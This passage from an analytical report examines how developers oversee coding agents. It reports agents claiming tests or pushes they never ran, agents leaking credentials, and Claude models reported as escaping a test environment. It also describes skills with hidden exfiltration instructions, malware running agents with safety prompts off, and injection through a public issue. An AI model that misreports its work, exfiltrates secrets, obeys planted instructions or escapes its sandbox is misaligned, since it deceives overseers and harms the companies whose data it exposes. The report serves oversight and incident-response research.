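The 84% is also weaker evidence of attention than it seems. The researchers counted waiting for the agent to finish as following it live, so a developer who sat in front of the screen thinking about something else could be included. Some of the skimming that the interviewees described might have counted too, in which case part of the contradiction comes from how the researchers defined following.

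Changes in the tools are unlikely to explain the rest, because the two studies were only a few months apart and many of the interviewees also used Cursor.

Task length is a more plausible explanation, but it does not account for why one group watched and the other didn't, since short runs make either choice easy. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their interviewees did not bother to watch because they mostly gave agents small tasks, which one developer said took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. But the tasks in the Cursor study, where developers did watch, must have been short too, since each developer sent about 14 prompts in a session of roughly an hour.

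The presence of an observer is probably the best explanation. The developers in the Cursor study were on a video call, controlling a researcher's computer remotely and thinking aloud as instructed, which made it hard to turn to their email while the agent ran. Most of them were also new to Cursor, and people tend to watch an unfamiliar tool. No study has tested this explanation by varying these conditions one at a time.

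A more recent study, *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), found that developers differ widely even when observed. In March 2026, the researchers recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. They classified every moment of the recordings as one of 14 activities, including monitoring the agent while it read files, edited code or ran commands. They also counted how many of 136 automated tests each developer's code passed, and scored how well the developer could explain the work afterwards.

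| Group | Developers | Tests passed (of 136) | Explanation score (of 14) | Session time spent monitoring the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on both measures | 4 | 104.5 on average | 10.8 on average | 24.7% |
| Many tests passed, weak explanation | 1 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Few tests passed, strong explanation | 1 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% |
| Weaker on both measures | 4 | 43.5 on average | 8.5 on average | 11.3% |

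The ten developers spent an average of about 19% of their sessions monitoring the agent. The 84% in the Cursor study is a share of prompts, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A developer who monitored for 12% of a session may have missed most of the agent's work or almost none of it, depending on how long the agent ran. Qiao and colleagues also warn that developers may have a window open without reading it.

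The developers who could explain their work had monitored more, but this may be a coincidence, since there were only ten people and two of the groups had one person each. One developer passed 112 tests, among the better results, but scored zero for the explanation. This developer said, "I didn't really look at any files," and could have told an investigator almost nothing about the session.

### Approval becomes a habit

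The makers of coding agents can observe how users respond to permission prompts instead of asking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which fits the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers put their effort into the plan and paid little attention to the steps.

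Anthropic also reports an experiment that tested attention directly. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

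The testers had less to lose than developers on their own machines, so the 13.6% may be lower than the rate in real work. The stakes were the same throughout, so they do not explain the decline. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to support replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer.

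Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that these decisions can be more deliberate. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners adjusted how closely they checked the agent's work according to their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time available and what could go wrong. They understood the agent mostly through what they could see, and were less sure how it used data or what it did in the background. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than a settled preference. This matters when a product offers "don't ask again", because a tired user can grant a standing permission with one click.

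Many developers no longer see most permission prompts. In Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node command. Such a rule permits almost everything, because a Python command can read or send any file the developer can.

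Automatic approval also grows with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over the same range of experience, users also went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

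Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight, since they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. This reasonably explains how people keep an agent on task, but it is less convincing for security. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. When an agent quietly reads a key and then fixes the bug as requested, the developer has no reason to interrupt.

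Long turns make watching harder still. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes, almost twice as long as three months before, and few people will follow a log for that long.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, so on that evidence it is much better than human review at stopping them. But with the automatic reviewer, developers see fewer of the agent's actions before they happen. After a theft, a developer who never saw a prompt cannot say whether the agent asked to read the key, so the investigator has to rely on the log.

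### When checking only the output is enough

Developers have good reason to ignore the log most of the time. They use agents to save time, and reading hundreds of tool calls would take up much of the time saved. Supervision is already tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of respondents found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up even with the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as trusting the plan or the test results are necessary adaptations, not laziness.

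The code is also what the company will run and maintain, and review and testing can catch many of the mistakes in it. Most individual actions do little harm. When Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents of all kinds, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The log isn't easy to use, either. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) wanted to see more than the final outcome, but often struggled to trust the agent's traces.

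For a prototype where the agent can't access any secrets, checking the output is probably enough. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the developer will notice when the program does the wrong thing and can undo the change.

This reasoning fails when an action does harm that doesn't show in the output and can't be undone. A leaked key, for example, changes neither the diff nor the test results, and replacing it stops further misuse only after someone has discovered the leak. An attacker who steers the agent with hidden instructions also has good reason to let it finish the task properly, so that the developer moves on.

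Output review, the check that developers rely on most, may also weaken over time, as the permission prompt does. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. The change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, which makes improvement in the agents a less likely explanation. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

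Many developers want to see more of what their agents do. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give an agent more autonomy, and in 35% of the 175 usable answers, they asked for agents that show what they are doing and why. One respondent wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log". Claude Code and Codex already write such a log, but it is far harder to read than a diff.

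## What closing summaries leave out, and whether full traces help

Developers who do not read the action log learn what happened in a session mainly from the diff and the agent's closing summary. The value of that summary depends on how much of the session it covers and whether its claims are true.

### How much of the log a summary covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured coverage in 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each closing summary into separate claims, such as "all tests pass". Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model handled the claims that the rules could not match.

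Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a summary and a log, omission averaged 0.906, meaning the average summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This figure is high mostly because the summaries are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims leave at least 55 of the 59 actions unmatched, an omission of at least 0.93 regardless of what the agent writes. The average is slightly lower because some sessions were short, and four claims cover a larger share of a short log.

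The matching rule raises the figure further because a claim that names a file matches only the first log entry for that file. If an agent edits `auth.ts` five times and reports "Updated auth.ts", four of the edits count as omitted, although few readers would feel misled. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

They also did not measure whether the omitted actions mattered. In the earlier example, the agent made five tool calls and reported, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now". Those two claims can match at most two actions, so omission is at least 0.60. A sixth call would raise that minimum to 0.67, whether it printed the `.env` file or only listed the files in a folder. The researchers counted 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as recursive deletes, but did not report how many of these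 the summaries mentioned. An investigator would learn more from that number than from the average for all actions.

The study's other measure of coverage, recoverability, has a similar problem. The researchers gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising the work, or other. They compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the list includes invented actions or omits real ones. The average was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. But a list of four correct actions scores only 0.13 against a log of 59, close to the median score of 0.14. The measure also covers only types of action, so a summary could score perfectly without revealing that the agent had read `.env`.

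Developers also cannot use a thin summary to pick out the sessions that need a closer look. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and they often depart from it. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps.

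The researchers then asked whether the summary was closer to the plan or to the log. They reduced all three to sequences of action types and calculated how much of the summary's sequence appeared, in order, in each of the other two. Summaries were not closer to the plan overall, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical summary was closer to the abandoned plan.

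An agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but then spend the session searching and editing without running any tests. A summary that followed the plan instead of the actual session would still list running the tests as the last step.

Part of this pattern is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the summary that matches the plan also matches the log, so the summary cannot be closer to the plan. But when the agent departs from the plan, the measure does not force the summary to be closer to the plan than to the log, and the relationship barely changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. The drift is probably real, but the measurement is coarse, with four claims and six action types. It covers the kind and order of the steps, not whether the reported outcome was true, and the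 study does not explain why the drift happens.

The drift is a particular problem for developers who review the agent's work assuming it followed the plan. A summary that resembles the plan supports this assumption even when the agent departed from the plan.

### Claims that the log does not support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared some individual claims with the logs by hand. One summary included the claim "All tests pass," but the log showed twelve actions, all of them text searches through the test files or file reads, and no test run. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, the shared copy of the project. Its log showed file reads, three edits and two commands that display the state of the local copy, but no push. A developer who trusted this summary would think colleagues had the changes when they existed only on one machine.

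The study cannot show how common such claims are, because its automatic checker was unreliable. The researchers used a model to decide whether the log supported each claim that the rules could not match. To test it, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's results. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the hand check found support for only 36%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, for a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the model had wrongly accepted the claim.

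The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35% of claims lacked support. The hand check does not give an error rate for summaries either, because it covered only claims that the rules had failed to match. The researchers also chose those claims to cover each of the model's possible verdicts, not to represent claims in general. The omission result still holds because a few wrong matches hardly change a figure based on four claims and 59 actions.

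### How agents misreport progress

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model extracted and classified 16,118 such episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and confirmed 93% as genuine.

The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes, or about 3,600. This is a share of the complaints, not of sessions or summaries. Typically, the agent had claimed that partial or unchecked work was complete. It described a feature as working, and the developer replied that it still failed, or it reported a successful upload, test or deployment, and the next message showed otherwise. In over a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when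 the required file was missing.

Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of messages, so the larger share does not mean that agents became less honest. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant growth when they looked at code editors and command-line tools separately. Misreporting accounted for 27% of complaints in command-line sessions and 20% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so the change of tools may explain part of the trend.

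Complaints also reveal only the misreports that developers noticed. A developer may accept a false "All tests pass" without checking, or may not know that the agent read a key its summary does not mention. The study does not independently confirm the one by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich either, because over a quarter of its sessions come from the same collection.

Sometimes an agent's claim is wrong even though the tests did run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated the success of the task, most often by calling unfinished work complete. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (a separate line of changes) and reported "Done," but the pull request it was supposed to update followed a different branch. A log of this session would show that the tests passed and the push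 succeeded. To find the mistake, a reader would have to compare the branch name with the developer's request.

A summary can also report results for code that the agent never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. The order of the log entries is enough to show this, because the last edit comes after the last run.

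False claims of this kind seem fairly rare in benchmarks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checked whether a relevant test followed the last code change whenever an agent declared its work verified. No such test did in about 4% of complete runs with one set-up (22 of 510) and 6% with another (32 of 510). An AI assistant made these judgements, which is a weakness given how lenient the checker in the omission study was. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

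Missing checks are more common than false claims to have checked. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions, divided into episodes that each began with a developer's request. They estimate that 23% of the episodes with code edits ended without any independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, 58% of them with no check in between. These figures measure how often a developer has to take the agent's word. They are not error rates, since the code may have been fine in many of these cases.

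### Does showing everything help?

Showing people the whole trace could help when summaries are incomplete or wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a general computer-use agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

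The first study used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists every step with explanations and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. In one task, they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

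The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, so a sensible list of steps can reassure a reader without showing that the agent carried out each step correctly.

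In the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the normal one. They were right in 37 of 48 judgements (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the normal one.

The new display had more effect on speed and confidence. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. When they missed the error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Both results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

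The way the researchers built the checklist may explain the misplaced confidence. They wrote it by hand from the agent's trace, and if the trace wrongly described a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. A coding agent's display would have the same flaw if it put a tick next to "All tests pass" because the agent had written so. The tick would help only if the software added it after finding a passing test run logged since the last edit.

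These studies used questions with right and wrong answers, mostly about information on the web. Developers may be better at spotting errors in their own code, but they have less reason to look for them than the participants, who knew their job was to judge the answers.

### Designs that make traces easier to read

Several research groups built displays in 2026 that organise an agent's log instead of listing it. The simplest is the timeline in *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026), which turns a log into a row of coloured rectangles, with blue for finding files, green for reading them, red for editing and yellow for running tests or other programs. The researchers ran the same agent on the same bug ten times and compared two runs that had taken a similar approach to the repair. In one, yellow repeatedly followed red because the agent tested its edits, while in the other no yellow followed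 the edits. If the agent in the second run claimed that its tests passed, a developer could see from the timeline that it had run none after editing.

The evidence for Agent ATO is limited to selected runs of one agent on two tasks, and nobody has tested whether it helps developers. It would also be of little help to someone investigating a stolen key, because a command that printed `.env` would appear in green like every other file read, and the investigator would have to open the steps one by one.

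Other designs start from the summary and link each claim to the actions behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) copies the transcript of a Codex session and has a model build a graph from it. The links show, for example, that a command produced a file, a test checked an edit, or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can click the final claim and follow the links back to the original log entries. In one example, an agent added a function to a Python library, ran its tests, then handled a case it had missed and added another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the function.

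Kim and colleagues present two worked examples but no test with users. They warn that the model may draw wrong links, so they keep the original records available. The omission study shows that this risk is serious. Its checker model also had to decide whether a log supported a claim, and it accepted far too many claims. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent's system attach evidence and a verification record to each claim from the start, which would leave less for a model to guess afterwards.

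Khan and Kumar K S also treat an agent's report as a claim that needs separate proof. Their prototype copies events from the agent's log into a ledger in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry invalidates every fingerprint after it, which would expose edits that a plain transcript hides. Someone who could rewrite the whole ledger could also recalculate the fingerprints, so a copy of the latest one has to be kept elsewhere. To keep secrets out, the ledger omits prompts, command text and tool output by default. It contained no credentials in their test, but an investigator with only the ledger could not see that a command was `cat .env`.

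Two more studies compared a new display with an ordinary one. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had 14 people check web agents' answers. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same searches and filters. *From Watching to Steering* tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's session as a graph and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten traces, half of them with VibeTrace and half with the normal log of the coding agent OpenCode.

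| Study | People | Correct, ordinary display | Correct, new display | Average time, ordinary | Average time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | 72.9% | 77.1% | 233 s | 221 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 75.0% | 82.1% | 168 s (correct answers only) | 130 s (correct answers only) |
| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 | 76% | 95% | 100 s | 44 s |

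All three displays saved time on average, but only VibeTrace clearly improved accuracy. The accuracy gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it.

The difference probably comes from the participants' tasks. In the VibeTrace study, participants knew from the questions what to look for, such as an error's location or cause, and the graph marked failures in red. In the other two studies, participants had to decide whether there was an error at all, as a developer does when reviewing an ordinary session. An investigator who already suspects that an agent read a key is closer to the VibeTrace participants and may benefit more from a good display. But a command that prints a key usually succeeds, so VibeTrace would not mark it in red.

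The evidence for other viewers is weaker. Five people compared *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) with a command-line viewer on tasks that suited a visual display, such as finding a command the agent had repeated at least 20 times. Five researchers gave their opinions of *TraceView* (2026), but the study did not test whether the tool helped them find errors more accurately.

Displays that start from an agent's claims also miss important actions that aren't evidence for those claims. Zhang and colleagues found that only 25% of the steps in 96 web sessions were needed to check the agent's answer, so hiding the rest makes sense for a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right. But if the agent read a key while it worked, that step is not evidence for "Fixed the auth bug", so the display would leave it out, just as the summary did.

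Listing the actions that no claim mentions would not solve this, because the list would contain about 90% of the log on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing developers which steps had no counterpart in the plan, but this would help little more, because by their measure 87% of the actions had none.

A more practical filter would select actions by what they touched. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* does something similar for destructive commands. A program compares the agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent executed such a command without mentioning it. The program uses counts and fixed word lists, so it does not depend on another model's judgement. A list of credential files could work the same way, and would show `cat .env` as a single line under the closing summary. It would still miss a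 key opened by a script that `npm test` runs.

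## Credential theft and leaks: what investigators could and could not establish

After a leak, an investigator can use only what the agent, the laptop and outside services recorded. Those records depend partly on how the credential got out, because a malicious add-on, malware and an agent's own mistake leave different traces.

### An add-on that copied a whole codebase

In February 2026, the security company Mitiga demonstrated the theft of a codebase through an agent skill. Mitiga's *007* describes a skill that gave Cursor sound advice on testing software but also hid instructions to work quietly and copy the project to a public repository standing in for an attacker's. Cursor did not fully comply at first, so the researchers asked it to revise the skill to need less input from the user, and it did. Cursor then wrote good tests, gave the user a neat summary and copied the entire project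 to the repository. The user had to respond only four times.

The empty log was a file called `skill-audit.log`. Mitiga describes it as Cursor's and shows it empty after two runs, but does not say what program, if any, was supposed to write to it. If none was, the empty file is not evidence of a logging gap. Cursor normally keeps its session history elsewhere, and Mitiga does not mention checking that history.

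Later versions of the story make stronger claims than the original. In a June 2026 press release, Mitiga said the theft happened "without user prompts and with no audit log", although the user had responded four times and the researchers had looked at only one log.

Several other records could have revealed the transfer. Cursor's transcript would probably contain the command that sent the files. Git stores the addresses of remote repositories in the project folder, so the attacker's address would remain there unless a later command removed it. The agent also left a public branch and an open pull request on GitHub under the name Cursor Agent.

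The branch would help an investigator most, because it contains exactly the files that left the machine, including any keys in them. But it is in the attacker's repository, and in the full attack Mitiga imagines, the attacker copies the contents and then resets the repository. The victim company's network records would show an upload to GitHub, which would hardly be unusual for a developer's laptop.

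Some skills may leave even less in the agent's log. Datadog's *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) explains that a Claude Code skill can include commands that run before the model sees the skill. The model never requests these commands, so investigators may not find them among the tool calls.

Mitiga controlled both ends of its experiment, but criminals also use skills to steal credentials. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected cloud credentials and private keys from developers' machines and build servers.

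### The Nx theft

In the Nx case, the thieves used agents that developers had already installed. Developers download Nx, a tool for building and testing software, about 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes how attackers published malicious versions on npm on August 26, 2025.

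A script in these versions ran as soon as someone installed the package. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists the script's targets, including cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, `.env` files and private keys. The script also used command-line agents such as Claude and Gemini to search the machine. *How Attackers Turned a Popular Build Tool Into a Credential-Stealing Machine* reports that the script ran these agents with their safety prompts turned off and saved the paths they found in a temporary file. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* calls this one of the first attacks to use local agents for credential theft.

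Victims could discover the theft by looking at their own GitHub accounts. kfchou's *s1ngularity* explains that the malware created a public repository in the victim's account and put the stolen data there. The malware encoded the data but did not encrypt it, so the victim, or any stranger who found the repository first, could decode the file and see what had been stolen.

Because the repositories were public, outsiders could measure the theft too. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 1,346 repositories and 2,349 secrets. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* gives totals of over 1,400 repositories and over 20,000 files. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* reports that another company, Wiz, found more than 1,000 GitHub tokens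 that still worked.

Attackers soon used the working tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Hive Pro reports that over 6,700 repositories were exposed and that many of the tokens remained valid for days.

The agents' own logs could have added a little to this evidence. If an agent kept a transcript, it would show the malware's search request and the files the agent found, but not the upload, because the script did that itself.

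The attack began when a flaw in Nx's automated build process, which BeyondMachines dates to August 21, let the attackers steal the token for publishing Nx packages. Okta blames phishing instead, but Hive Pro also describes the flaw. According to Kaspersky, Nx's developers had already fixed the flaw, but nobody noticed the theft until the attackers used the token on August 26. The token still worked because the fix did not cancel it.

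### A leak without an attacker

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar on November 22, 2026, describes a leak that a coding assistant caused on its own. During a routine code review, the assistant could not find its configuration file and read all the computer's environment variables instead. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Its later output included the admission "I leaked secrets".

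TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer AI Scout, a commercial product. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had presented the product in October as a way to see a company's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. NordLayer is therefore the likely source of the findings, and it has an interest in showing that agents leak secrets without anyone noticing. The tag does not show how anyone identified the ten sessions or confirmed the leak.

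The agent's admission is weak evidence for either. A model bases such a statement on its current conversation and normally has no memory of earlier sessions. The count of ten probably came from stored transcripts or monitoring software.

The passwords leaked at least in the sense that they left the machine and reached the model provider. The company has that exposure to clean up, and it may also have a theft to investigate if the passwords reached anyone else.

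An ordinary request can spread credentials further. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a project's environment file, summarise the configuration in an online document and email the link to colleagues. The agent copies the credentials into both the document and the email because nothing indicates which parts of the file it may share.

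A better-documented accidental leak became public in the same month. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. When a developer chooses "Don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval in a local settings file, along with any key in the approved command. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and published transcripts.

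These files give investigators unusually good evidence. The saved rule contains the key and the permission the developer gave, and the repository's history shows who published the file and when. But anyone else who finds the file can use the key until the developer replaces it.

Accidental leaks can also involve images. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that developers at more than 300 organisations had published over 13,000 internal images on GitHub through their agents. The developers had asked for screenshots to accompany their changes, and the agents put them where anyone could see them. A scan for keys in text files would miss a password in one of these images.

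### The five questions

The table covers the five questions an investigator has to answer in each of the three main cases. For Mitiga's experiment, it shows what a victim of the same attack could find out.

| Question | Mitiga's skill | Nx | The ten-session leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the key? | The public branch shows which files left, with any keys in them | The agent searched for files; the uploaded data shows what the script took | Yes, according to the press report; the transcripts could confirm it |
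| Which session read it? | Cursor's local history, if it survives | One that the malware started, around the time of installation | Ten sessions, identified by an unknown method |
| Where did the key go? | To the attacker's public repository | To a public repository in the victim's account, then to anyone who copied it | To the model provider; anything further needs command and network records |
| Who authorised the action? | The user installed the skill but did not knowingly approve the transfer | Nobody; the malware turned the prompts off | Someone asked for a code review; only a record of permission decisions shows who allowed the reads |
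| What else was reachable? | Everything the developer's account could open | The same, plus the private repositories that the stolen tokens opened | The same, including every environment variable |

In both attacks, the best evidence of what left the machine was the copy the attackers sent to GitHub. If they had sent the data to a private server instead, victims would have had to rely on their own records.

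Those records can be very informative when they survive. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who had installed both agents on a computer that investigators later examined. The investigators recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the tools the agents had used. The attacker had left the files in place, but anyone with the same access could have deleted them.

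### Why the cause changes the remedy

Whatever the cause, the company should cancel the exposed key before investigating. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stopping the task, cancelling the key, and only then preserving the transcript and tracing where the key went. Cleanup comes later, because deleting the exposed text too soon would destroy the evidence. The steps needed to prevent a second leak depend on why the agent read the key.

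*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) compares agents to employees who cause harm with legitimate access. The usual definitions of an insider threat require access but not intent to harm, so they cover an agent that means no harm. The remedy, however, depends on whose intentions the agent was carrying out.

If a malicious skill stole the keys, the company has to remove it from every machine before putting new keys there, or the skill can steal those too. Li and colleagues point out that a user approves a skill once and it then keeps its permissions, so the next theft may not trigger a prompt. The company also has to find out who else installed the skill, and a list of installed skills would help more than a log of one session.

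If the agent followed an injected instruction, there may be nothing to uninstall. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Leak Private Data Without Hacking* describes how researchers at Noma Labs obtained data from private GitHub repositories by hiding a command in a public issue. The agent was authorised to read the data, so alarms for unauthorised access did not apply. Deleting the issue stops that one attack, but outsiders can post another. A more lasting remedy is to keep private data away from agents that read text from strangers, or to stop those agents from sending anything out.

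The company also has to check whether the injected instruction changed anything on the machine. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can write to certain configuration files can make code run later, when another program opens them. If the company only replaces the stolen key, the new one could be stolen in the same way.

When an agent causes harm by mistake, there is no attacker to shut out. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* found no attacker in 188 of 344 verified incidents at companies (55%). The incidents include damage to production systems as well as leaks, so the figure does not measure how often credentials are leaked by accident. They do show that an agent can seriously harm a company while only trying to finish its task.

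In such cases, the company should make the credentials unavailable to the agent. A warning in the conversation is not enough because it doesn't carry over to the next session, which may be why one agent read the same kind of file in ten sessions. A rule against reading `.env` is better, but it may cover only the agent's file tool. The *Handbook* suggests testing this with a made-up key. The user asks the agent to read the file, confirms that it refuses, then asks it to run a script that prints the contents, first with the sandbox off and then with it on.

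To choose the right remedy, an investigator needs to know what happened just before the agent read the key. The agent might have run `cat .env` after loading a skill, reading a bug report with hidden instructions, or failing to find a setting. The log entry for the command would look the same in each case, so a company that logged only commands would know that the agent had read the key but would have to guess which remedy it needed.

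### A key read on March 1 and abused on April 15

The evidence may be gone before anyone looks for it. Suppose that on March 1 an agent prints a `.env` file containing a cloud key, and a thief gets the key. On April 15, the company notices charges on its cloud bill for computers that nobody there started. That is 45 days after the agent printed the key, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default.

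| Date | Age of the transcript | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 days | The agent prints the key |
| March 31 | 30 days | The transcript reaches the deletion limit |
| April 15 | 45 days | The company notices the abuse |

On April 15, the investigator can expect transcripts only from March 16 onwards. Even if none of them contains the key, the investigator cannot rule out the agent's involvement, because the transcript from March 1, the day of the leak, is missing. Lengthening the retention period now would protect the later transcripts but would not recover the missing one.

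The old file may still exist if nobody has used Claude Code on that laptop since March, so the investigator should copy the transcript folder before anyone starts the program.

The cloud provider's log can narrow down when the key leaked. If it shows a stranger first using the key on April 10, the leak happened sometime between the day the company created the key and then. A record that covers this case has to last at least 45 days, plus the time it takes someone to save a copy.

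Real delays can be longer. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of three outside organisations. It found the incidents by searching 141,006 stored test sessions, according to Adaptive Security's *AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Two of the organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them. The cases dated back to April (Lumenova AI, 2026), so a 30-day retention limit could have deleted the earliest sessions long before the review.

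### Replacing every credential within reach

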